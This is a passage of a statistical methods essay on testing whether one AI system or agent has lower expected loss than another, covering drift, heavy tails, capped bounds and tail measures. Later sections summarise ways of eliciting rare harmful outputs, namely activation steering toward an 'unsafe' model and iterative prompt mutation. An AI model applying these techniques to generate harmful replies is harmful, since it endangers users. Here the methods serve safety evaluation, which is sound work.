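Subsampling needs no choice of lags, but its blocks must be long enough for the dependence to fade within them. With 100 weeks of data, the block length is 15, and a block statistic cannot exceed √15, or 3.9. If the weekly differentials are normally distributed and neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.9, T falls outside ±3.9 in about a third of samples even when the expected losses are equal. The test rejects in all of these samples and probably in others (own calculation). Frederiksen and colleagues report better results for such correlations, but their series have at least 1,000 observations.

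### When the difference between two systems changes

Deployment data are more likely to violate stationarity than the other assumptions. The expected loss differential can change when a developer updates a model, a company adds a safeguard, new customers bring different tasks, or attackers find a new technique.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) study this problem in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*. Their null hypothesis is that the expected differentials average zero over the sample period. Under this hypothesis, either the two systems are equally good throughout or each is better for part of the time.

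The sample average still estimates the right quantity, but the Diebold–Mariano test overestimates its standard error. The test measures every deviation from a single overall mean. If A is worse before an update and better after it, the deviations are mostly positive in the first period and mostly negative in the second, which looks like strong serial correlation. For the Newey–West estimate with m lags, the theorem of Harvey and colleagues works out as

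estimated long-run variance ≈ true long-run variance + (m + 1) × V,

where V is the variance of the expected differential over time (own calculation from their general formula). Analysts use more lags in larger samples, so the second term keeps growing. The test statistic shrinks, and the false rejection rate falls to zero. The power still approaches 100% for a fixed difference, but the test misses small differences that it would detect if the expected differential were constant.

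In their simulations with 150 independent observations and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected differential moved smoothly from −a to a. The nominal 5% test rejected 5.0% of the time when a was 0, 1.0% when a was 0.3 and 0.1% when a was 0.5. In these cases the shift is hard to see in a plot of the data, so an evaluator might not suspect a problem.

They solve this by estimating the changing mean in each period as a weighted average of nearby observations, with the closest counting most, and measuring deviations from that estimate. With 150 weeks of data, their settings give weights shaped like a normal curve with a standard deviation of about five weeks. The numerator of the test does not change. In the simulations above, the modified test rejected between 4.9% and 5.0% of the time for every value of a, and it kept nearly all its power. It was less accurate under strong serial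 correlation, rejecting up to 8.8% of the time with 75 observations. Harvey and colleagues recommend simulated critical values for small samples because the result is sensitive to the settings.

The correction can change a conclusion. In a comparison of two forecasts of UK house prices one quarter ahead, over 132 quarters, it lowered the p-value for the average absolute error from 0.21 to 0.04. For forecasts of US economic growth, where the difference between the methods was more stable, the two tests mostly agreed.

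### A patch that reverses the ranking

Suppose two agents process 1,000 batches of invoices in date order. Agent A costs on average €500 more per batch than B until it is patched after batch 500, and €500 less afterwards. The differential is independent across batches and normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of €1,000. Over the whole period, the two agents have equal expected losses.

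The correct critical values for T are about ±1.75. But the statistic for a block of 47 batches averages about 3.1 if the block comes from before the patch and about −3.1 if it comes from after. Pooling these statistics gives critical values of about ±4.3. T almost never falls outside this range when the two systems' expected losses are equal, and it seldom does when they differ moderately. The table compares several tests (own calculation). Its last column gives the difference in average loss that, when added to every batch, each test would detect half the time.

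| Test | False rejection rate | Difference detected half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 2.8% | €69 per batch |
| Diebold–Mariano, six lags | 0.1% | €103 per batch |
| Subsampling, blocks of 47 | almost never | about €170 per batch |
| Diebold–Mariano with local means | about 5% | about €62 per batch |

The last row relies on large-sample theory. The paired t-test does better than subsampling here because it ignores the order of the batches. Shuffling the batches before subsampling would have nearly the same effect, but only because they are independent. If they were serially correlated, shuffling would hide that correlation, and the test would reject too often.

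Frederiksen and colleagues describe a version of subsampling that subtracts the overall sample mean from each observation. This does not solve the problem, because the overall mean in the example is close to zero and subtracting it barely changes the block statistics.

With infinite variance, the drift has the same effect. In a block of length b, a constant advantage adds an amount proportional to b, while the random variation grows only like b^(1/κ). The block statistics therefore move away from zero at the rate b^(1 − 1/κ), upward before the patch and downward after it. The two advantages cancel in the full sample, so T does not move away from zero. The critical values keep widening, and the false rejection rate falls to zero (own calculation).

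A patch can also change which agent causes most of the extreme losses. If A causes 90% of them before the patch and B causes 90% after it, the tails are symmetric over the whole sample. But each block comes mostly from one period, so its tails are skewed. This violates subsampling's requirement that each block resemble a smaller version of the full sample.

A company choosing between the agents now may not care about the average over both periods, since it can no longer buy the old version of A. If it knows when A was patched, it can compare the agents on the last 500 batches alone. The modified test of Harvey and colleagues is more useful for judging past performance, or when changes are frequent and their dates are unknown.

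### Drift and infinite variance together

The modified test requires the differentials to have slightly more than two finite moments, so it does not cover a tail index below 2. This limit matters in practice because the procedure cannot distinguish an isolated disaster from a temporary change in the agent's expected loss. With 150 weeks of data, a single €1 million loss raises the estimated local mean by about €79,000 in its own week and €48,000 five weeks away (own calculation).

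*Subsampling for heteroskedastic time series* (Politis, Romano and Wolf, 1997) extends subsampling to series whose distribution changes over time. Its theorem for the mean still requires all observations to have the same expected value and a finite moment of order greater than two. The variance of a block's total, divided by the block's length, must also approach the same limit as the block grows, wherever the block starts. Losses that vary more on weekdays than at weekends can meet this condition, because a long block contains both. A patch that permanently doubles the standard deviation violates this condition, and a patch that changes the expected differential violates the requirement of a common mean.

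Their more general theorem has no moment condition. It requires the distributions of the properly scaled block statistics, averaged over all blocks, to approach the same limit as the distribution of the full-sample statistic. Series with infinite variance or some kinds of drift could in principle meet this condition, but someone would have to prove it for each kind. The patch example shows that some kinds of drift do not meet it.

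*The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays* shows that the block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of data, is also valid for a broad class of dependent series with changing distributions. Its variance estimate is robust to changing variance, but doesn't help if the variance is infinite.

Cavaliere and colleagues take a different approach, the wild bootstrap. The analyst subtracts the sample mean from each observation, then repeatedly flips the signs of the deviations at random and calculates a new mean. Every artificial sample contains all the extreme values at their original size, so the method does not depend on how often resampling picks them. It needs no block length or estimate of the tail index, and it works for any index between 0 and 2.

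In their simulations with a tail index of 0.5 and 500 observations, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true centre of the distribution 89% of the time. Wild bootstrap intervals did so 97% of the time, or 95% when the analyst used deviations from the median. In a typical sample, these intervals were less than 1% as long as an exact interval that ignored the sizes of the observed extremes.

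Cavaliere and colleagues state that the wild bootstrap also remains valid when the scale of the data changes over time, provided it takes only a few different values and each covers a stable share of the sample. They add that methods based on the unconditional distribution of the mean, including subsampling, are not valid in such cases. That criticism applies less to T, because if the observations are independent and change only in scale, dividing by the root of the sum of squares removes the effect of those changes in large samples (own calculation).

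But the proof requires independent observations that are symmetric around a common centre, and the standard critical values already work fairly well when the tails are symmetric. When one system causes most of the extreme losses, the true distribution of the average is skewed, but random sign flips produce a symmetric one. The wild bootstrap therefore helps little in the cases where the Diebold–Mariano test performs worst.

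| Method | Dependence allowed | Change over time allowed | Tails allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling (Frederiksen and colleagues) | fades with distance | none | finite variance, or κ between 1 and 2 |
| Local means (Harvey and colleagues) | fades with distance | mean and variance | more than two finite moments |
| Subsampling (Politis and colleagues) | fades with distance | some, with a constant mean and similar block variances | more than two finite moments |
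| Wild bootstrap (Cavaliere and colleagues) | none | some changes of scale | κ between 0 and 2, symmetric |

None of the four covers a skewed, infinite-variance series in which an update changes the expected differential. Coroneo and Iacone mention newer sequential tests that make no assumption about dependence, but these require bounded loss differentials, so they don't apply to monetary losses with no upper limit.

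In a controlled evaluation, the evaluator can avoid much of the problem by keeping both systems' versions fixed, choosing the tasks in advance and treating related tasks as a group. In deployment, the two difficulties make each other worse. A company needs a long record to see the tail of its losses, but a longer record spans more updates. At 300 incidents a year, collecting the roughly 800 needed to show that a tail index of 1.5 is below 2 would take 32 months. At the rate Trout and colleagues report, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone would double eight times in that period (own calculation). The earliest losses in the record would come from agents very different from those in use at the end.

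## What can an evaluator do instead of, or besides, testing mean loss?

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no test of expected loss works unless the evaluator assumes something about losses that are not in the sample. The available remedies therefore differ mainly in their assumptions and drawbacks.

### Why every test of the mean needs an assumption

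Suppose agent A loses $1,000 on every task and agent B never loses anything. A test based on 1,000 tasks finds B cheaper 80% of the time. Now suppose B has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion on each task. Its expected loss rises to $1,000 per task, the same as A's, so the null hypothesis of equal mean loss is true. But 99.9% of samples of 1,000 tasks contain no such loss and are unchanged, so the test still finds B cheaper at least 79.9% of the time (own calculation).

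Making the disaster rarer and proportionally larger pushes that lower limit as close to 80% as one likes. The same construction works for any test and any real difference, so a test's worst-case false rejection rate is at least as high as its power. A test that keeps false rejections to 5% for every possible distribution therefore detects a real difference at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

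The evaluator needs an assumption that excludes rare, enormous losses, such as a cap or a model of the tail. Assuming finite variance isn't enough, because B's losses still have finite variance after the change. Testing until the result looks clear doesn't help either, because the theorem also covers trials in which the evaluator decides after each task whether to continue. For quantities that cannot be negative, such as harm scores, the argument rules out any useful upper confidence limit on the mean (Chen 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*).

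### When the largest possible loss is known

If no task can cause a loss greater than M, an evaluator can calculate limits on the expected loss that hold at any sample size. Suppose an agent causes no loss in n tasks. The highest loss rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. Since each loss is at most M, the expected loss per task is at most about 3M/n.

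For a cap of $10 million and 1,000 tasks, the limit is $30,000 per task. In the earlier example, agent A steadily loses about $1,000 per task and agent B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million. An evaluator who runs the Diebold–Mariano test after 1,000 tasks will usually conclude that B is cheaper. A trial without a large loss cannot support this conclusion, because the limit on B's mean loss is still $30,000 per task. B would have to complete 30,000 tasks without a loss to bring the limit down to A's $1,000.

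When the sample contains losses of various sizes, the evaluator can change each loss x to M with probability x/M and to zero otherwise. This leaves the expected loss unchanged and turns the data into a count of losses of size M, for which exact binomial limits are available. It also discards a great deal of information. With M at $10 million, A's thousand losses of $1,000 would usually all become zeros, and A's limit would then be $30,000 too (own calculation). Müller cites more refined methods for data with known bounds, but they also have to allow for a loss of M that the sample happened to miss.

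Knowing which tasks could cause the largest losses helps much more. Suppose only 1 task in 100 involves a $10 million account, and no other task can lose more than $10,000. The company tests B on 500 tasks of each kind and sees no losses. Weighting the two groups by their real frequency gives an upper limit on B's mean loss of about $810 per task, which is below A's $1,000 (own calculation). If B lost $10 million on 1 task in 10,000 overall, it would do so on 1 in 100 of the high-value tasks, and the trial would probably have caught about five such losses. The company needs reliable figures for the maximum loss and frequency of each kind of task.

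### Modelling the tail

Without a cap, the evaluator can assume that the tail has a regular shape and estimate it from the largest losses in the sample. Müller's more robust t-test does this for data with finite variance. It separates the eight largest and eight smallest differentials from the rest, then combines three approximations:

1. The extreme differentials on each side follow an extreme-value distribution, whose location, scale and tail index are unknown.
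2. The average of the remaining differentials is approximately normal, because they no longer include the extremes.
3. Removing the extremes shifts that average away from zero even if the null hypothesis is true, and the size of the shift depends on the same unknown tail parameters.

The test rejects a zero mean only if the data are implausible under it for a wide range of tails. Müller used a computer search to find a powerful rule that keeps false rejections at or below 5% within this approximate model. The search takes about an hour, but he has published the results, so applying the test is quick.

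The table shows how often nominal 5% tests rejected a true null hypothesis in his simulations.

| Distribution | t-test, n = 50 | Müller's test, n = 50 | t-test, n = 500 | Müller's test, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Lognormal | 10.0% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Pareto, κ = 2.5 | 13.6% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% wide and lopsided | 18.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

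Bootstrapping the t-statistic, a common alternative, helped much less. In the last row, its false rejection rate at n = 50 was still about 18%. Müller proves that when the tail index is between 2 and 3, the bootstrap's error shrinks no faster than the ordinary t-test's as the sample grows.

The drawback is wider confidence intervals. With 50 normally distributed observations, they were 10% wider than the t-test's. For a symmetric distribution with a tail index of 3, where the ordinary t-test already works, they were about 40% wider.

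The default version of Müller's test needs at least 50 independent observations, and a variant with four extremes on each side needs 25. Zeros hardly count toward these minimums. In Müller's example, 99% of 5,000 observations are zero. The other 50 carry all the information about the tail, so the sample is no better than one of 50 observations. The same applies to a red team with 50 incidents in 5,000 attempts.

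In most trials of 1,000 tasks, Müller's test would still wrongly show agent B to be cheaper. When the sample contains no $10 million loss, the differentials look like ordinary values around $1,000, with no sign of a heavy tail. The test also rejects only when a close equivalent of the ordinary t-test does, so it cannot detect a difference hidden by one huge incident. It is most useful when the sample contains dozens of incidents of varying size. For a tail index between 1 and 2, Müller points to methods by Liang Peng and Joachim Johansson, which estimate each tail's contribution to the mean separately but need samples large enough to estimate the tail index well.

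### A t-test on a few groups

If the tasks fall into a few independent groups, the evaluator can average the loss differentials within each group and run an ordinary t-test on the averages. *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* (Ibragimov and Müller) shows that this works even if tasks within a group depend on one another in unknown ways. The number of groups can stay as low as two, whereas subsampling needs a growing number of nearly independent blocks.

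In the earlier example of ten weekly invoice differentials from five client companies, the group averages are 6, 2, −2, 4 and 5 thousand euros. Their mean is 3 and its standard error is 1.41, so the statistic is 2.12. This is below the critical value for five groups, 2.78, so the test does not reject (own calculation).

The method relies on a 2005 theorem by Nail Bakirov and Gábor Székely. If the group averages are independent and normal with the same mean, a 5% t-test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, however much their variances differ. The test is therefore valid even if one client's losses vary far more than another's. The theorem also covers averages that are normal with a random variance, which include every symmetric stable distribution. So the test remains valid when the differentials have infinite variance, as long as their tails are symmetric.

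A test with few groups has less power than one that uses the true variance. The largest loss is 32 percentage points with four groups, 13 with eight and 5.8 with 16. Ibragimov and Müller's *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters* gives a two-sample version for systems that ran on different tasks.

Asymmetric tails undermine the guarantee. Suppose the differentials are independent with κ = 1.1 and p+ = 0.9, and the expected losses are equal. Each group average then has a 90% chance of favoring the system with more of the extreme losses, and all eight averages in an eight-group test favor it 43% of the time. At κ = 1.5 this happens only about 3% of the time. Rare disasters cause the same problem even when their losses are capped. With 10,000 tasks in ten groups, the test falsely rejects about 37% of the time in the $1,000 against $10 million example, as often as the Diebold–Mariano test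 (own calculation). Larger groups help only once each is likely to contain several severe incidents.

The choice of groups can also change the result. In *The T-Statistic Approach to Inference for Inequality Indices*, Herault and Jenkins (2025) divided simulated income samples into groups at random 1,000 times. In some comparisons of inequality between samples of 10,000 incomes, whether the test rejected the null hypothesis depended on the division. Taking the median p-value over all the divisions gave nearly the same conclusions as a standard large-sample test, but Herault and Jenkins say the properties of this rule need more research. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using natural groups, such as clients or kinds of attack, and fixing them before the trial.

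### Measuring something other than the mean

Expected loss is hard to estimate because it gives full weight to the rarest disasters. Other measures can be easier to estimate, but they describe a different property of the losses and may rank the systems differently. The table compares agents A and B from the $10 million example on five measures, with A's losses having a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $100 (own calculation).

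| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $1,000 | neither |
| Rate of losses above $100,000 | practically 0 | 1 in 10,000 | A |
| Expected loss, counting at most $1 million per task | $1,000 | $100 | B |
| Average of log₁₀(1 + loss in dollars) | 3.0 | 0.0007 | B |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of tasks | $1,270 | $100,000 | A |

An evaluator can compare how often each system causes a severe incident, which has the simplest exact test. If the two rates are equal, each task on which exactly one system causes a severe incident is equally likely to count against either. A two-sided 5% test can then reject equal rates only if there are at least six such tasks, and if there are exactly six, they must all count against the same system. This holds for any distribution of losses if the tasks are independent. But the test counts a $200,000 loss the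 same as a $10 million one, and at B's rate, a trial would need about 79,000 tasks for an 80% chance of at least six severe incidents (own calculation).

Capping the loss counted per task at $1 million guarantees finite variance and makes large incidents less dominant. It also removes 90% of B's expected loss, and any cap below $10 million makes B look better. A cap is appropriate if the harm the evaluator cares about stops at the cap, as a firm's own losses do at bankruptcy.

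**Logarithms.** The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which has finite variance. A loss of $10 million then counts only 2.3 times as much as one of $1,000. Adding 1 to each loss avoids taking the logarithm of zero but makes the result depend on the currency unit. If agent C loses $100 on every task and agent D loses $100,000 on one task in three, D has the lower score when losses are in dollars, but C does when they are in thousands of dollars (own calculation).

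An evaluator can compare the **average loss on the worst 1% of tasks**, which finance calls the conditional value at risk. According to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), Nitsure and colleagues proposed in 2024 to rank language models by this measure because average win rates are too favourable to risky models. It reflects the size of the worst losses but not the shape of the tail. An agent that loses $100,000 on 1% of tasks gets the same score as B, which loses $10 million on 0.01% of tasks.

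For a risk-averse buyer, the average of the worst 1% of losses may be the right measure, but it is even harder to estimate reliably from a trial than the mean. In 1,000 tasks, the worst 1% is ten tasks. B's ten worst losses are all zero in 90.5% of trials, so B usually looks better than A, although it is actually about 80 times worse on this measure. If a single $10 million loss does occur, B's estimate is $1 million, ten times the true value (own calculation). Averaging only the worst losses also leaves the tail index unchanged, so if the variance was infinite, it still is.

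### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes severe incidents more common during testing, then corrects the results for this. The simplest version oversamples dangerous tasks. In the earlier red-team example, half of the test invoices were fraudulent. This produced about 15 large losses, but it could also rank the two systems in the opposite order from real use. Weighting each kind of invoice by its real frequency corrects this, if the company knows how common fraud attempts are.

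Other disasters come from randomness in the system itself, since a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when the researchers took only each model's single most likely reply, with both responding harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

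To find such replies with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues construct an unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and add the average difference while it writes. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of replies, h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original and the unsafe model. Suppose half of 500 replies are harmful, and each harmful one is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the original. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably have included no harmful ones (own calculation).

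The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A company that knows what an incident costs can multiply that cost by the estimated probability to get an expected loss, without waiting for the incident to happen in a trial.

The unsafe version must be able to produce every kind of harm that the original can. If it is much less likely than the original to give some harmful reply, that reply will rarely appear but will get a very large weight when it does, so a few observations again dominate the average. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harm reliably. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies from small open models, not on agents carrying out long tasks.

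Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. An evaluator with a precise estimate for one wording therefore still knows little about the expected loss over all the wordings users might choose.

RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), estimates how often a model gives severe responses and requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It makes small changes to these prompts, accepting only changes whose responses remain at least that severe, until it has a new set of 1,000. Then it repeats the selection with a higher threshold. Because each round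 keeps a tenth of the prompts, the final estimate is the share of severe responses in the last set, multiplied by 0.1 for every round.

The severe behaviour tested was producing at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), which wastes computing resources. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.5% of responses reached this length after three rounds, which gives a probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found only one such response on average (own calculation).

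RareTrap needs milder versions of a disaster to guide its search. If an agent either loses $10 million or loses nothing, no intermediate result shows which prompts are closer to the disaster. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts by a random formula based on a second language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They warn that the results are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. RareTrap can compare two systems on the same prompts, but the systems' expected losses depend on what real users ask.

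Making severe failures common may also be dangerous, even during an evaluation, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They study extrapolation instead.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

Extreme-value extrapolation uses the highest scores in a smaller test to estimate how bad the worst deployment cases will be. Schwarzer and Niekum use a method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The evaluator gives each test task a continuous risk score, such as a transformed probability of a harmful reply, so that near misses count too. With n tasks, the estimated probability that a new task will score above the i-th highest score is i/(n + 1). The evaluator plots the logarithm of this probability against the score for the top ten tasks, fits a straight line and extends it to rarer cases.

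If the score is the logarithm of a financial loss, a straight line means that the losses follow a power law, and its slope is −κ. Suppose that in 999 tasks the tenth-largest loss is $10,000 and the largest is $100,000. A line through these two points gives a tail index of 1 and predicts that one task in a million will lose more than $100 million. If the largest loss had been $50,000, the predicted threshold would be about $6 million (own calculation). Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such methods always use far fewer observations than the full sample.

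The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of task that cause the worst scores in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a curved tail can bias the forecast in either direction, and that a missing kind of task makes it too low.

A test of the method used real user prompts marked as toxic, each scored by the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one of the worse cases, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others.

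Angell and colleagues report more accurate predictions of worst-case risk, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the same requests, using 30% for estimation and 70% for checking. The checking set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the estimation set (own calculation) and contained the same kinds of request.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its forecast is accurate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could do this before release, but an evaluator comparing two existing systems would be altering the systems by fine-tuning them.

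Extrapolation is better suited to warning that unseen losses could be large than to deciding which of two systems has the lower expected loss. An evaluator who uses it should report how the forecast changes with the number of top scores in the fit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* also sets checks in advance, including checks of how well the model fits and whether the estimate stays stable as the threshold changes.

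### What to publish beside the p-value

A p-value doesn't show whether one incident or a hundred produced the result, but the evaluator can show this with a few figures for each system. The figures below are for the first invoice trial, in which agent A made 100 mistakes of €50 and agent B made one of €40,000 (own calculation).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 1,000 invoices | 100 | 1 |
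| Average loss per invoice | €5 | €40 |
| Largest incident's share of total loss | 1% | 100% |
| Average without the largest incident | €4.95 | €0 |
| 95% interval for expected loss | €4.10 to €6.00 | €1 to €220 |

The intervals assume that A's mistakes always cost €50 and B's always cost €40,000. Under that assumption, the trial measured A's expected loss fairly precisely, but B's could be anywhere from a fifth of A's to more than 40 times A's. The Diebold–Mariano statistic of −0.87 does not show this difference in precision.

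The evaluator should also repeat the test without the largest incident. Here the statistic changes from −0.87 to +10.5, which is a change from no detectable difference to apparently overwhelming evidence for B. The ranking therefore depends on how often that incident would recur. The test on all incidents should remain the main result, because only it compares expected losses.

If the sample contains no severe incident to leave out, the evaluator can publish the number of independent tasks (n), the largest plausible loss on a task (M) and the resulting limit of 3M/n. Readers who see a high limit beside an observed average of zero would know not to rely on the p-value.

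The choice of cap, severity weights or loss measure can reverse the ranking, so the evaluator should fix these before seeing the results and report results under at least one reasonable alternative. The evaluator should do the same for the way related tasks are grouped. Publishing both systems' losses on every task would let others check these choices and, once enough such data exist, estimate the tail balance of real comparisons.
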